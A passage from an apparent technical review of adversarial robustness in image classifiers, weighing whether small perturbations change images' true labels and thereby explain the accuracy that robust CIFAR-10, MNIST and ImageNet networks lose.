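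The study's stricter version also requires the classifier to be correct on nearby images that have their own labels. Under this requirement, the certified accuracy of its CIFAR-10 network fell from 60.1% to 54.3%, and that of its Fashion-MNIST network from 73.8% to 41.7%. The accompanying theorem counts every input with any label uncertainty as an unavoidable error, whether one annotator dissented or the annotators split evenly. Human annotators disagreed about more than a third of CIFAR-10 images, so this rule would put the limit below 67% even at a radius of 0.

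### Why distant training images don't settle the question

One objection to such bounds is that real images of different classes lie far apart. In Pydi and Jog's CIFAR-10 data, cat and dog images are separated by more than ten times the benchmark radius. But Bartoldson and colleagues found hundreds of images that people could no longer label correctly after a change of at most 8/255.

Both findings can be true, because we can infer little from the distance between two sampled images about the images between them. Suppose a photo of a cat and a photo of a dog are a distance D apart. Somewhere on the straight line between them the picture stops being a cat, and somewhere it starts being a dog. At least one of the two photos therefore loses its label within D/2. This is only an upper limit, and the picture could already become unclear at D/20.

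Tramèr and colleagues built a distribution in which a perturbation smaller than the usual distance between oppositely labeled inputs can change the true label. Apart from some weaker features, each input consists of two numbers. The first is 1/2 or −1/2, and its sign is the true label. The second is 1 or −1. In the curated data used for training and testing, it has the same sign as the first number about 99% of the time, but in the wider world the two are almost unrelated. Inputs with opposite labels are nearly always 2 apart in the curated data, yet moving the first number by slightly more than 0.5 changes the true label.

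A classifier that uses only the second number is right 99% of the time, and an ℓ∞ adversary with radius 0.99 cannot change its output, so its constant-in-the-ball risk is 1%. Its error-region risk is 100%, because the adversary can always reverse the first number without changing the sign of the second.

MNIST seems to contain features of this kind. Its digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so even an unlimited sample might never include the grey, half-changed digits from the experiments. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 in MNIST but would be of little use for handwriting in general. Networks they trained with shifted and rotated digits agreed with viewers more often on the altered images, though still less often than an ordinary network.

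The separation of sampled images determines the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk a classifier can have on those images. Someone has to look at the altered images to find out whether a classifier labels them correctly.

### When label change can explain lost accuracy

If a perturbation changes an image's true label but the result is an image the data distribution never produces, the change cannot force a classifier to mislabel ordinary images. The clearest example is MNIST, where people changed their answer for at least a fifth of the digits at radius 0.3. Every network that Tramèr and colleagues tested, robust or not, still agreed with viewers on 99% of unaltered digits. Robust training on MNIST makes a network wrong about altered digits without making it noticeably worse on ordinary ones.

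On the photograph benchmarks, the loss of accuracy is much larger and there is less evidence that small perturbations change the true label. The last column shows Bunzel's average architecture-matched gaps.

| Benchmark | Human evidence at this radius | Standard accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 7.3% of images invalid after attacks on one network | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | no count | 3.5 points |
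| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | two images shown to an audience | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | no count | 8.5 points |

For CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, the similarity of the two numbers in the first row doesn't show that label change explains the accuracy loss. Chowdhury and Urner's bound allows a loss as large as the share of inputs near the Bayes boundary, and that share could exceed 7.3%, because nobody searched for the changes most likely to fool people. But the loss reaches this bound only if giving one label to the whole ball around some genuine images means mislabelling about as many others. The measured distances between cats and dogs suggest that images with different labels are very rarely that close.

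In Bunzel's leaderboard figures, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 have an average accuracy of 93.7% on unaltered images, compared with 87.5% for all 98 robust networks. If label change forced the loss of accuracy, the most robust networks should instead be among the least accurate. Larger networks and more training data probably account for much of the difference, but neither could recover accuracy that the data made impossible. Label change could still be responsible for part of the remaining gap of about six points to the best ordinary network.

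Under the ℓ2 norm, label change is an even less likely cause. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each colour value by only about 2.3/255. When Sharif and colleagues attacked a network with perturbations 12 times that length, viewers' accuracy fell by four points, though it fell by 36 on images designed to fool people.

There is too little evidence to say how often small perturbations change the true label in ImageNet and CIFAR-100. Tramèr and colleagues cite an ℓ∞ perturbation of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower curtain, another ImageNet class, but that is four times the benchmark radius. The evidence here doesn't show that label changes are common enough at 4/255 to reduce accuracy by 8.5 points. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, some of them closely related dog breeds, so a smaller change might be enough for some pairs. Finding out how many would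 require human viewers to label images perturbed at that radius.
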